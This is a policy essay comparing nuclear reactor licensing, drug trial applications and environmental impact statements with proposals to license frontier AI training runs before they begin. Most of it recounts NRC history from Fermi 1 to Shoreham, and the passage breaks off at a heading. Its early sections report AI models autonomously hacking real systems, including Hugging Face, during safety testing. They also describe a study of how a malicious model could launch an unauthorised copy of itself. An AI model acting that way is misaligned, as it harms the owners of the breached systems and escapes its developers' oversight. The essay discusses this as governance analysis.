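# Licensing on a prediction: what nuclear construction permits, drug trial applications and environmental impact statements offer the regulation of AI training

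## What does it mean to license something on the strength of a prediction?

Ex ante licensing forbids an activity until an authority has approved it. Usually the authority can examine what it approves, as when a learner sits a driving test or a restaurant opens its kitchen to an inspector. Some licences are granted before there is anything to examine. In the United States, a utility can get permission to build a nuclear reactor while the design is still preliminary. A drug company seeks clearance to give a compound to people when only animals have taken it, and a federal agency must publish the expected effects of a major project before committing to it. Some researchers would treat the training of the most capable AI models similarly. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) lists development licences among the options for governments, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation,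 an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that regulators might in time approve individual training runs in advance.

The case for licensing on a prediction rests on timing. A rule triggered by what an AI model can do cannot apply before training, because the model does not exist yet. Applying it after training may be too late, because by then someone may have stolen the model, the developer's staff may have used it for months, or it may have done damage during a test.

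### What a developer knows before training, and what only afterwards

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts by exposing the model to data. A training run is the whole computation that produces a model, from pretraining on large amounts of data to fine-tuning on narrower material and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for outputs that score well. Engineers measure the size of a run in floating-point operations (FLOP). According to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), one Nvidia A100 chip running for a week at its rated speed performs about 1.9 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations. At that rate, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take about ten thousand such chips a year.

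During training, the developer saves intermediate versions of the model, called checkpoints, which people can question, test or copy much as they could the finished model. A capability evaluation tests what a model or checkpoint can do, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a piece of software. Some evaluations are benchmarks, in which every model is given the same questions, and others are red-teaming exercises, in which experts probe one model for particular dangerous abilities. A capability forecast is the developer's estimate, made before training, of what the finished model will be able to do.

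Anderljung and colleagues define frontier models as highly capable foundation models (models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. The definition contains a prediction, and they chose "could" deliberately because many of the practices they propose apply before anyone knows whether a given model is dangerous.

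Nobody can measure a model's capabilities before training, so regulators have turned to training compute, which developers can at least estimate. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply; the EU's AI Act has one at 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Large runs are expensive and developers plan them closely, so an estimate of the compute exists before the run starts, and data-centre operators can help check it without seeing the model. Compute is a less reliable guide to danger. Heim and Koessler describe a chain of correlations in which compute tracks the model's loss (its error in predicting data), loss tracks capabilities, and capabilities track risk. Each of these correlations is loose, and techniques applied after pretraining can improve a model as much as five to twenty times more compute would.

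They therefore want to use the threshold as a first filter to pick out the models that deserve proper evaluation. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that without such a filter, evaluators would spend their time on thousands of tests of models that foreseeably pose no risk, and that many of the alternatives, such as the number of users, can be measured only after release. This is a fair defence of the filter, but it does not solve the timing problem. A regulator can use a compute threshold to decide which run to examine before it begins, but not to determine what the run will produce.

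### Why the finished model may be too late

Carmakers crash-test a car before they sell it, which makes sense because the main danger is to the people who will ride in it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) explains why testing just before release suits powerful AI less well. METR, which evaluates AI models, points out that a model can harm outsiders before its release if thieves steal the weights, employees misuse it in secret, or it pursues goals that nobody intended, inside the company or even during training. METR also observes that training is harder to undo than release. A company can withdraw a model from the public and forbid its staff to use it, but someone can still steal the weights as long as they exist.

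The models behind the major AI products spend months in internal use before the public sees them, according to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier*. METR has since begun to study the danger models pose during this period. Wiblin's *Landmark new METR report* describes part of this work, in which a tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic trying to work out how a malicious model could launch an unauthorised copy of itself there.

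In 2025 much of this rested on argument. In July 2026 OpenAI's models autonomously broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during safety testing, as Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported. Anthropic and Meta then said their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, concluded that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm".

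These incidents are strong evidence against any rule that applies only at public release, but weaker evidence for requiring a permit before training. The models were already being tested, so a rule on how to contain such tests, or a compulsory evaluation of an earlier checkpoint, might have dealt with the danger without a forecast. Theft is a risk earlier, since weights are worth stealing as soon as the model is any good. But a government could require strong security for every training run above a given size without predicting what the model will be able to do. A forecast is needed only when training is about to produce a model for which no available safeguard is good enough. METR addresses this case when it urges developers to forecast capabilities and avoid building models that their safeguards cannot handle.

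### Licences, lawsuits and disclosure

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) explains what people mean when they ask for an AI regulator modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration. It calls the FDA's method approval regulation. The regulator requires a firm to run tests before it takes the next step, then uses the results to decide whether the firm may take some or all of that step. Approval regulation requires both the tests and the power to refuse. An office that grants a licence to any firm that pays a fee practises ex ante licensing, but not approval regulation.

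A disclosure duty gives the government no veto. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in 2025, required developers of the largest models to report certain test results to the government, but the developers still decided whether to go ahead. Under liability, a court orders the firm to pay after harm has happened, and the prospect of paying is supposed to make the firm careful beforehand, so nobody in government has to predict anything. But liability requires an injured party who can prove the cause and a defendant with enough money, and it is doubtful that a developer could pay for harm on the scale that defines a frontier model. The instruments can be combined, as they are for medicines.

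A regulator typically wants more evidence than the firm would want for itself, and the regulator's power to veto pushes the firm to run more experiments and follow the regulator's methods more closely than it otherwise would. Carpenter and Ezell note that most of the cost of such a system comes from those experiments and little from the decision.

This method is also harder to apply to a training run, because there is no product to experiment on before the run. A regulator could approve the run in stages, using tests of each checkpoint to decide whether it continues, but would have to base permission for the first stage on evidence about smaller models, earlier models and the developer's security. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that frontier AI yet meets the conditions that make approval regulation work for drugs. They still see a reason to ask whether approval should also cover training, because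 an unreleased model is much easier to steal and use than a failed drug candidate, which hardly anyone would seize for another purpose.

### Two ways to be wrong, and two reasons

A licensing forecast can miss a hazard, so that the authority approves something dangerous, or raise a false alarm, so that it burdens something harmless. For a forecast of given quality, reducing one kind of error increases the other. Heim and Koessler observe this tradeoff in compute thresholds for AI training. A threshold below the current frontier creates a wide margin of safety but burdens developers whose models turn out to be harmless, while one above the frontier spares those developers but may let a dangerous model through. To reduce both kinds of error, the regulator needs a better forecast.

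A missed hazard is also easier to discover than a false alarm, because something usually goes wrong. When a regulator refuses a project over a false alarm, nobody builds it, and often nobody finds out that it would have been safe. The visible record of a licensing system therefore understates its false alarms, which gives a regulator whom the public judges by that record a reason to lean towards refusal.

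Either error may occur because the forecaster misjudged the size of a known hazard or because nobody had identified the hazard. Ordinary risk management handles these problems in separate stages. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) distinguishes identifying risks, which means finding the sources of harm and the events that could follow, from analysing them, which means estimating their likelihood and severity. For drugs, analysis is the larger task. Toxicologists know that many compounds strain the liver, they know what to measure, and they have statistics from thousands of earlier patients.

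Regulators have less evidence to rely on with AI at both stages. Carpenter and Ezell distinguish events that people can name but cannot assign odds to, which economists call Knightian uncertainty, from events that nobody has imagined. As a warning, they cite the stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. By that description, the tests included the hazard but underestimated its size, which is a milder failure than missing a hazard nobody had imagined. Testers who can probe only for what they have thought of will do worse when a model has a capability that no earlier model had.

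A regulator can guard against a hazard of uncertain size by demanding a margin, such as a thicker wall, a smaller first dose or a lower threshold, but a margin protects against an unlisted hazard only by luck. The useful measures against unlisted hazards are an open-ended search for problems and points at which the work can still be stopped if something unexpected turns up. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores AI developers' safety policies, treats the search for unknown risks as a separate criterion. At least one developer's policy scored zero on it, with no procedure for such a search by the developer's own staff or by outsiders.

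### What three existing regimes know when they decide

A construction permit is the first of two approvals for a nuclear plant, and it allows the holder to build the plant but not to operate it. The applicant submits a preliminary safety analysis report to the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process*, the report covers the design, the site and the plant's response to hypothetical accidents. The rule, which FindLaw reproduces, lets the commission issue a permit even when some safety features still need research, provided that the applicant has a programme to settle the open questions before construction is due to end. The permit does not approve the safety of any design feature unless the applicant asks for that. The commission therefore decides from measurements of the site and calculations about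 the plant, before anyone has tested the plant itself.

A final NRC rule lets applicants draw on earlier authorisations of demonstration reactors by the Department of Energy or the Department of War, so some designs may have a related reactor already operating when they apply. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a 553-page proposal to rewrite the wider rules. Granting a construction permit early is tolerable because a plant without fuel cannot have a nuclear accident. The operating licence is a second approval, which depends on a final safety analysis report and comes before the dangerous phase begins. A model in training has no such inert phase, because its capabilities grow as the run proceeds.

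An investigational new drug application, or IND, comes later in the life of its product. The sponsor, usually a company, already has the compound and has tested it on animals, but as a rule no human has taken it. The forecast is that the animal results are a good enough guide to what a chosen dose will do in people. If the FDA is not satisfied, it can stop the trial with an order called a clinical hold. The first trials test for basic toxicity, usually in healthy volunteers. The licensed activity is itself the test of the forecast, and if the forecast is wrong, people can be harmed immediately, though only a small number.

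An environmental impact statement, or EIS, is the forecast that a federal agency must publish under the National Environmental Policy Act before a major action that would significantly affect the environment. For a new reactor, the NRC issues a draft, takes comments from other agencies and the public, and answers them in a final version. The agency can survey the existing land, water and wildlife, but it has to predict the effects of a project that nobody has built. It compares those effects with the effects of the alternatives. The act requires the agency to consider the forecast but not to choose the safer course, so an agency that predicts serious damage may still approve the project if no other law forbids it.

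## How does a nuclear construction permit approve a reactor before its design is finished?

Under Part 50 of the US nuclear regulations, the NRC can issue a construction permit before a reactor's design is finished because it decides later, before anyone loads fuel, whether to grant an operating licence. How well this protects the public depends on how much the NRC leaves for that second decision and how free it is to refuse once the owner has built and paid for the plant.

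### From application to operating licence

A company files its preliminary safety analysis report, and NRC staff check whether it contains enough information for a review. If it does, they hold a public meeting near the site and begin the review. According to the NRC, the staff examine the site and design described in the report, the radioactivity the plant would discharge in normal use, the emergency plans and the company's competence to run a reactor. They publish their conclusions in a safety evaluation report. A separate review covers the plant's environmental effects.

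The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent group of experts that Congress established in the Atomic Energy Act, then reviews the application and the staff's report. It meets in public and advises the commissioners, who may disregard its advice.

The Act also requires a public hearing before the NRC issues a construction permit, even when nobody objects. A board of one lawyer and two technical experts has traditionally held the hearing, and opponents can petition to take part as full parties. If there are no opponents, the hearing is mainly a check on the NRC staff's review. Nobody contested the permit for a reactor at Kemmerer, Wyoming, for example, and in the NRC's *Memorandum and Order* the commissioners considered whether the staff's review was sufficient to support the required findings.

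The permit sets the earliest and latest dates for finishing the plant, and it lapses if the company misses the latest date without good cause. NRC inspectors oversee construction while the company's engineers complete the design. The company then files a final safety analysis report, which covers the finished design, the plant's operating limits and its response to accidents. The staff and the advisory committee also review this report, but this time there is a hearing only if someone whose interests are at stake asks for one. The commission can issue the operating licence only if it finds that the plant will adequately protect the public.

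### What the NRC must find, and what it may leave for later

Section 50.35 of the regulations, which FindLaw reproduces, contains the forecast itself. When the design is incomplete, the NRC may issue a permit if it makes four findings:

1. The applicant has described the proposed design, including the principal architectural and engineering criteria, and has identified the major features that protect the public.
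2. The applicant will supply any further information that the safety analysis needs in the final report, and this information "can reasonably be left for later consideration".
3. Where a safety feature still needs research, the applicant has described the feature and will carry out a research programme reasonably designed to resolve the safety questions about it.
4. On this basis there is reasonable assurance that the applicant will resolve those questions by the latest completion date in the application, and that it can build and operate the plant at the proposed site without undue risk to the public.

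The first three findings concern what the applicant has described and promised. The fourth contains two predictions, that the research will succeed in time and that the plant will be safe. The regulation attaches no probability to "reasonable assurance". The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which regulated reactors before the NRC, explained in 1959 that it required less assurance for a permit than for an operating licence, so the same phrase covers two standards of proof.

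Suppose a new fuel has to hold its radioactive contents at temperatures at which nobody has yet tested it for long enough. The NRC could still issue the construction permit if the applicant had planned suitable tests and there was good reason to expect them to succeed before the completion date. It could also require regular reports on the results. If the tests went badly, the applicant would have to change the design or it would not get an operating licence.

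The second finding gives the NRC the most discretion, because the rule has no list of what can wait. A sensible way to decide is to consider how hard each item would be to change later. An operating procedure can wait for years because it can be rewritten without rebuilding anything, but a mistake in the foundations is very hard to correct once the reactor stands on them.

A construction permit normally leaves design features unapproved. When the commissioners authorised the permit for Kemmerer, they stressed that their decision "does not constitute approval of the design", as Power Magazine's *A Historic First* reported. The NRC can therefore reject a pump or a shutdown system at the licence stage without reversing an earlier decision, and the company bears that risk. A company that wants more certainty can request early approval of a feature, but it must then finish that part of the design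 sooner and support it with more evidence.

### Fermi 1 and the argument about momentum

In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company (PRDC) applied to build Fermi 1, a fast breeder reactor, on the shore of Lake Erie, about 35 miles from the centre of Detroit. A fast breeder uses fast neutrons to turn non-fissionable uranium into plutonium, making more fuel than it consumes. Engineers had little experience with the type. The advisory committee told the AEC that it had too little information to be confident that the reactor could run at that site without endangering the public. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Power Reactor Co. v. Electricians* (1961), the committee's report was "at best noncommittal" about the reactor's probable safety. The AEC still issued the permit in August 1956, without a public hearing, which the law then allowed. To get an operating licence, PRDC would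 have to demonstrate fully that the final design was safe.

Three labour unions objected. After long hearings the AEC kept the permit in force, finding reasonable assurance that PRDC could safely operate a reactor "of the general type proposed" at the site. It also conceded that nobody had positively established that such a reactor could run without a credible possibility of releasing significant quantities of fission products, the radioactive remains of split atoms. In 1960 a federal appeals court set the permit aside. It ruled that the AEC had to make the same definitive safety finding before construction as before operation.

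The Supreme Court reversed that decision by seven votes to two. Justice Brennan wrote that Congress had plainly intended a permit, then construction, then a licence, and that the statute did not specify the safety finding needed for the permit. The AEC's regulation did, and it worded that finding more tentatively than the one needed for a licence. Brennan accepted the AEC's reading of its own rule, partly because reactor technology was changing fast. "Problems which seem insuperable now may be solved tomorrow", he wrote, perhaps during construction. The AEC had followed the same procedure for all nine developmental power reactors it had permitted, and the congressional committee that supervised it had never suggested a change.

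The unions feared that PRDC would have spent so much by the time of the second decision that the AEC would not dare to refuse. Brennan replied that the AEC had no authority to consider the investment, as its own lawyers conceded, and that the Court would not assume the AEC would exceed its powers. He added that PRDC had knowingly accepted the risk of losing everything. He also listed the safeguards still to come. The advisory committee would investigate again, the unions could demand a hearing and go back to court, and PRDC could raise the reactor to full power only in steps, each of which required a public hearing and the AEC's approval.

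Justice Douglas, joined by Justice Black, thought a rule against considering the company's investment would not be enough. Once a company had invested millions, he wrote, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant". He added, "No agency wants to be the architect of a 'white elephant.'" Legally, he argued that the Act contained a single safety standard and treated a construction permit as a licence, so the AEC had to apply the standard before construction or not at all. A congressional report supported him by stating that the AEC must license a plant if the company built it according to the permit.

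Brennan dismissed that statement as a slip, and he had good evidence. Industry witnesses had complained to Congress that, under the bill, a company might build a reactor and then fail to get permission to run it, and Congress had left the bill unchanged. Brennan has the better argument about what the statute means, but the majority said little about how agencies behave beyond presuming that the AEC would follow the law.

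The licensing record neither clearly supports nor refutes Douglas's view. By the early 1980s the NRC had never refused a licence for a power plant, as he might have predicted. But an older NRC brochure, *Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process*, reports that about 100 plants began the process without completing it, while 126 received operating licences. Some of the weaker projects may have dropped out before the agency had to refuse them.

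### What the fuel melt does and does not show

PRDC finished Fermi 1, and the AEC licensed it to operate in 1963. On 5 October 1966, while operators were raising the reactor's power, a zirconium plate that had come loose at the bottom of the vessel blocked the flow of liquid sodium coolant to part of the core, and two fuel assemblies partly melted. Radiation alarms sounded, and the operators shut the reactor down. There was no abnormal radioactive release to the surroundings. PRDC needed almost four years to find the cause, clean up and restart the reactor, and in 1972 it decided to close the plant permanently.

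The accident supports the dissent less than it first seems to, because the fuel melted after the AEC had issued the operating licence. By then the agency had made the definitive finding that the unions wanted, with a finished design to study. It would have known less in 1956. By most accounts the designers added the zirconium plates late in the project, as an extra safety measure. If so, no review at the permit stage could have examined them. The unions' stricter rule would have prevented the accident only if it had stopped the reactor from being built.

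The damage to the core does not contradict the AEC's prediction that the reactor would pose no undue risk to the public, but it does not confirm the prediction either, because a larger blockage might have ended differently. The accident is also poor evidence for or against Douglas's claim about momentum. Testing that claim would require finding out whether AEC officials gave PRDC the benefit of the doubt in 1963 because the reactor was already there, which the cause of the melt does not show.

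The accident does support one safeguard on Brennan's list, the gradual rise in power. The AEC's two safety reviews had not prevented the failure, but Fermi 1 was running well below full power when coolant stopped reaching those assemblies. The fuel was therefore producing much less heat than it could have, which limited the damage.

### How Part 52 moved the proof to an earlier stage

Companies' objection to the two-step process was almost the opposite of Douglas's. After finishing a plant, they could face a contested hearing on questions they had thought settled, while paying interest on a reactor that earned nothing. In 1989 the NRC created an alternative, Part 52, to make licensing more predictable.

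The NRC's rule *Early Site Permits; Standard Design Certifications; and Combined Licenses* (1989) introduced several approvals that a company can use together. An early site permit approves a site before anyone has chosen a reactor for it, and lasts ten to twenty years. A design certification approves a standard reactor design that companies can build at different sites. A combined licence merges the two steps of Part 50 by authorising construction and, subject to conditions, operation.

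To get a combined licence, a company must supply essentially the same information that Part 50 requires for an operating licence. Because the design is largely complete, the NRC no longer has to forecast the plant's safety from a preliminary one. It still has to check that the company builds the plant as designed, which it does through inspections, tests, analyses and acceptance criteria (ITAAC). For example, a licence might require a test to show that a cooling pump delivers at least a stated flow. The company performs the test, and the NRC verifies the result. Once the NRC finds that the plant meets all the criteria, it can authorise operation without a second full safety review.

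ITAAC also limit what opponents can contest at the final hearing. At least 180 days before the company plans to load fuel, the NRC gives notice and the public can ask for this hearing. According to an NRC paper on the 1989 rule, petitioners must make a prima facie case that the plant fails one or more of the acceptance criteria. Opponents who think the criteria are inadequate, for example because none covers a hazard they have discovered, cannot raise this at the hearing and have to ask the NRC to change the licence through a separate procedure.

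Under Part 50, a company can start building early and learn as it goes, but it has no guarantee of a licence. Part 52 gives it much firmer protection against the NRC changing its mind. The NRC can alter a certified design only if the design broke the regulations in force when it was certified, or if adequate protection of the public requires the change. But the company must complete the design before its first approval and may need formal permission to depart from it, a requirement that caused trouble at the Vogtle plant in Georgia.

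The regulator also gives up some flexibility, since it has to choose the right tests years before anyone can perform them. This is reasonable for a familiar reactor, because engineers know most of the ways it can fail. Choosing the tests is harder for a first-of-a-kind design, and it would be harder still for an AI model, because nobody can list its abilities before training the way an engineer can list the components of a plant.

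### Part 53 and the reforms of 2025 and 2026

The NRC wrote Part 50 around light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as coolant. Developers of other types had to ask for exemptions. TerraPower's sodium-cooled Kemmerer reactor needed four, covering its fuel, the analysis of emergency cooling, the owner's finances and the method of classifying safety equipment. In March 2026 the NRC completed Part 53, a third set of rules that developers can use for any type of reactor. According to Nuclear Engineering International, Part 53 lets designers use risk analyses to determine their safety requirements, and NRC officials expect reviews to take 18 months or less.

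In a risk analysis of this kind, engineers list the sequences of events that could lead to an accident, estimate how often each would occur and how much radioactivity would escape, and use the results to decide which equipment needs the most scrutiny. Kemmerer was the first power reactor whose application relied fully on such a method. An analysis made for a construction permit is weaker because the design is preliminary, and engineers have to estimate failure rates for parts that may not have been chosen or built yet. Part 53 still requires that kind of prediction. *10 C.F.R. § 53.1333*, as published by Go Syfert, repeats the findings of section 50.35 almost word for word.

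Deadlines have changed the process more. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which gave the NRC 18 months to overhaul its rules, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). The order also set deadlines of 12 to 18 months for licensing decisions. The NRC has since revised or proposed to revise nearly every stage of Part 50. In April 2026 it adopted a rule, *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026), that loosened the procedure for uncontested hearings. In July the NRC (2026) proposed to let companies begin some early site work as soon as its staff accept an application for review.

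In the autumn the NRC made two changes that affect the evidence behind the forecast. In October it completed its rule on using results from government demonstration reactors. Applicants must identify any differences in design, site or hazards between the demonstration and the commercial plant that could affect safety, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). In November the NRC limited its advisory committee's work to safety-significant issues, including those that involve "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies, as Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports. The first change could improve a forecast, because measurements from a similar reactor replace some of the calculations. The second keeps the committee's role for new designs but reduces outside scrutiny of designs the NRC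 considers familiar.

The NRC issued three construction permits for advanced reactors in 2026, all to projects that chose the two-step route. Kemmerer received its permit in March. The staff had planned a 27-month review, and World Nuclear News' *NRC issues construction permit for first Natrium plant* reports that they finished it in 18. A small reactor at Clinch River in Tennessee received its permit in September after a 14-month review (NRC, 2026). The third permit, issued in November, covers four gas-cooled reactors at Long Mott in Texas, beside Dow's chemical plant.

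### Does a faster review weaken safety?

Long Mott has drawn the sharpest criticism. In *Approval of Construction of Four Containment-Free Reactors is Another Clear Sign*, Lyman (2026) argues that the NRC met its deadline only by postponing safety questions it should have resolved before allowing construction. Edwin Lyman directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. His main concern is that the Long Mott design has no containment, the heavy structure around a conventional reactor that holds in radioactive material if the fuel is damaged. The design relies almost entirely on the fuel itself to hold that material in.

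The fuel consists of small coated particles. World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026) describes the coating as, in effect, a separate containment for each particle, stable up to very high temperatures. The designers expect this to justify an emergency planning zone of 400 metres, compared with 16 kilometres for conventional reactors. Lyman objects that nobody has demonstrated that the fuel can contain its radioactive material in a severe accident.

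Defenders of the reforms see faster review as a sign of competence. Adam Stein of the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours nuclear power, told Power Magazine that the Kemmerer review was more efficient and still rigorous. Some evidence suggests that the staff have become more productive. Their review of a second test reactor from Kairos Power reportedly took 60% fewer staff resources than the first, because they could build on what they had learned. That reduction is believable for two similar reactors from one company, but it is a weaker defence of the schedule for Long Mott, since the NRC had never before approved a reactor with that kind of core.

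Both sides can appeal to section 50.35. The rule allows the NRC to postpone safety questions, so postponing some at Long Mott does not show that it did anything wrong. Lyman has to show that the NRC could not reasonably leave the question of containment for later, and he has a good case. A containment structure is large and affects the layout of the whole plant, so adding one to a half-built reactor would cost far more than including it from the start. If the fuel did poorly in tests, the NRC would have to choose between requiring an expensive reconstruction and interpreting the results generously, which is the position Douglas feared.

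The pressure is small for now because Dow has not decided whether to build Long Mott. World Nuclear News reports that construction could begin later this decade. If the evidence on the fuel arrives before Dow commits its money, the company can change the design cheaply and the NRC can insist that it do so, but the permit does not require Dow to wait for that evidence.

The deadlines may prove a bigger problem in the operating licence review. In 1961 Brennan could point to a later review with no deadline. If the staff now postpone a difficult question to finish a permit on time, they will face it again in a licence review that also has a deadline. TerraPower plans to apply for its operating licence at Kemmerer in 2027 or early 2028, according to News From The States. That review should give the first real indication of whether the NRC can resolve what it postponed, and whether it is willing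 to delay a reactor already under construction.

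## What happened when predictions about reactors proved wrong?

Under the two-step process the regulator has a second chance to catch a wrong prediction, but by then the plant has been built. In the 1970s and 1980s the AEC and, from January 1975, the NRC found serious errors in what they had accepted for plants under construction or in operation. They usually ordered changes and let construction or operation continue. The changes addressed real dangers, but they came when altering a plant costs most.

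### The emergency cooling tests

A reactor still produces heat after the chain reaction stops, because the fission products keep decaying. If a large pipe breaks and the coolant escapes, an emergency core cooling system has to flood the core within minutes or the fuel will melt. By the late 1960s reactors had grown so large that the AEC no longer expected containment to hold after a full meltdown, and it relied on the cooling system to prevent one. Nobody had tried such a system on a power reactor that had lost its coolant. Manufacturers used computer models to predict how these systems would perform, and the AEC issued permits and licences based on the results.

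Early in 1971, engineers at the federal reactor testing station in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a small rig called Semiscale. They heated a nine-inch simulated core with electricity, let the water escape through a simulated break and pumped in emergency coolant. Steam pressure kept the coolant away from the core, and about 90% of the coolant ran out through the break. The rig only roughly resembled a power reactor, so the result did not prove that any licensed plant was unsafe. But it surprised the engineers, and the AEC had no better experiment to rebut it.

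On 29 June 1971 the AEC published four interim criteria for these systems and applied them at once. Its explanation, quoted in a court opinion in the Environmental Law Reporter (1975), cited the Semiscale tests and recent design changes by industry. Opponents were raising the problem in one licensing case after another, so the AEC moved the argument to a single national hearing. The hearing ran from January 1972 to July 1973, with about six months of sessions. Some of the AEC's own scientists testified that they did not trust the computer models. The AEC continued to license plants during this time. Ralph Nader and Friends of the Earth sued to stop twenty of them, as Environmental Law Reporter's *Injunction Sought Against Operation of Twenty Nuclear Power Plants* (1973) reported, but the plants kept running.

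The AEC announced its final rule in December 1973. It set a limit of 2,200°F (about 1,200°C) on the temperature of the metal tubes that hold the fuel. The AEC also prescribed, in an annex called Appendix K, how companies must calculate that temperature. They have to assume the reactor was running at 102% of its licensed power and that decay heat is 20% above the standard estimate. For a break in a pipe that feeds the vessel, they must also leave out all the emergency water injected while escaping steam could be blocking it, because nobody knew how much of that water would reach the core.

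A regulator can license this way when it knows which quantity is uncertain and which direction of error is dangerous. But the approach was much more cautious than necessary. From 1978, engineers in Idaho ran loss-of-coolant tests on a small working reactor, and the fuel stayed much cooler than the Appendix K method predicted. In 1988, the NRC began to accept realistic calculations from companies that also estimated the uncertainty in them.

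### The fault near Diablo Canyon

A regulator can check a site by measurement before anyone builds on it, which makes the mistake at Diablo Canyon, on the Californian coast, harder to excuse. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) received construction permits for two reactors there in 1968 and 1970, and designed them for a modest earthquake. According to the Committee to Bridge the Gap, a campaign group critical of the plant, local opponents had asked for one afternoon at the permit hearing for a geologist to testify about a possible fault nearby. PG&E objected and the licensing board refused. One board member dissented, wanting to settle the question before anyone poured concrete.

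Two oil-industry geologists then identified the Hosgri fault, about three miles offshore. According to the group, the plant was already 80% built. It is unclear whether the local geologist would have pointed to this fault, but looking for faults at the hearing would have cost little.

The NRC had PG&E reassess the plant for a magnitude 7.5 earthquake on the Hosgri fault, with peak ground acceleration of 0.75 g, nearly twice the original figure. PG&E strengthened the structures, and in September 1981 the NRC licensed the first reactor for low-power testing. Within days PG&E disclosed that engineers had used the wrong unit's layout, a mirror image of the right one, in some of the new earthquake calculations. The Christian Science Monitor's *US panel spots key errors in A-plant's quake safety* reported that NRC investigators also found PG&E had apparently underestimated the weight of safety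 equipment resting on steel braces. In November the NRC suspended the licence. The Economist's *Nuclear reactor's licence suspended after faults found* reported that the NRC had never suspended one before and put the cost of the plant at $2.3 billion. The first reactor did not enter commercial service until May 1985, and by the time both reactors were running the cost had passed $5 billion.

In Senate testimony, the Committee to Bridge the Gap (2014) argued that the NRC had relaxed its rules each time another fault was found. The NRC had wrongly assured the public that further undiscovered active faults nearby were essentially impossible. Geologists later identified several, including the Shoreline fault in 2008. The NRC's defence is that the Shoreline fault would shake the plant no harder than the earthquake PG&E had already prepared for. If so, the margin added for one missed fault also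 covered the next because both would damage the plant by shaking it, but that margin would not have protected the plant from a fire.

### Browns Ferry and Three Mile Island

On 22 March 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama held a candle to a cable opening to check for air leaks, and the flame ignited the foam sealant. The fire burned for about seven hours, damaged some 1,600 cables and disabled the emergency core cooling systems of one reactor. Operators used pumps meant for other purposes to keep the core covered with water, and no significant radiation escaped. The plant's two operating reactors stayed shut for about eighteen months. Repairs cost around $10 million, and replacement electricity cost far more.

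The AEC had recognized fire as a hazard and required protection against it. But reviewers had missed that one fire could disable several systems meant to back each other up, because their cables ran close together although their pumps were separate.

In 1980 the NRC adopted a fire rule for plants licensed before 1979. Owners could separate a system's cables from those of its backup with a three-hour fire barrier, a one-hour barrier, or twenty feet of space containing nothing combustible. The last two options also required detectors and automatic sprinklers. Any of these is easy to design before a plant is built, but in these plants the cables were already in place, and the NRC ended up granting hundreds of exemptions.

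The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania began on 28 March 1979, at a reactor that had entered commercial service three months earlier. A relief valve stuck open and coolant drained away. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but operators thought it meant the valve had closed. A reading on another instrument made it seem that the system held too much water, so they reduced the flow of emergency cooling water. About half the core melted. Little radioactivity reached the public, but the reactor never ran again, and the clean-up took until 1993 and cost about $1 billion.

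Licensing reviews had concentrated on the largest pipe breaks because reviewers assumed that a plant able to survive those could survive a small leak. The emergency cooling that people had argued about for years did start at Three Mile Island, but the operators turned it down. Much the same sequence had occurred in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the same kind of valve stuck open and operators also cut back the emergency cooling before they realised what was happening. Engineers at the manufacturer had urged clearer instructions, but no warning reached Three Mile Island in time.

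After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC issued no full-power licences for over a year. In 1980 it ordered many changes at about 70 operating reactors and dozens more under construction. Owners had to install instruments that showed the actual position of relief valves and warned when the core was not being cooled enough. They also had to retrain operators, put a technical adviser on every shift, and have workable emergency plans for everyone within about ten miles.

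### Shoreham and the missing evacuation plan

The emergency planning requirement doomed a reactor at Shoreham on Long Island, about 60 miles east of Manhattan. The Long Island Lighting Company got its construction permit in 1973, when the AEC required much less planning for the surrounding area. In 1983 Suffolk County concluded that it could not evacuate residents safely and refused to take part in a plan, and New York's governor supported the county. The company finished the plant in 1984 and tested it at low power, but could not get a full licence without an acceptable emergency plan.

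In 1987 the NRC changed its rules so that it could consider an emergency plan written by the utility when state and local governments would not cooperate. In April 1989 it voted 4–0 to grant Shoreham a full-power licence, the first it had based on such a plan, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Shoreham Gets OK to Operate at Full Power*. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #74* recounts that six weeks earlier the utility had agreed to hand the plant to a state agency for one dollar. The plant never supplied commercial electricity. The Long Island Power Authority gives the original estimate as $65 million and the final cost as nearly $5.5 billion.

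The prediction that failed at Shoreham was that local governments would help protect residents from the plant. The NRC never found the reactor itself unsafe. The county had no power to refuse the construction permit, but it could withhold the help that the operating licence came to depend on.

### The backfit rule

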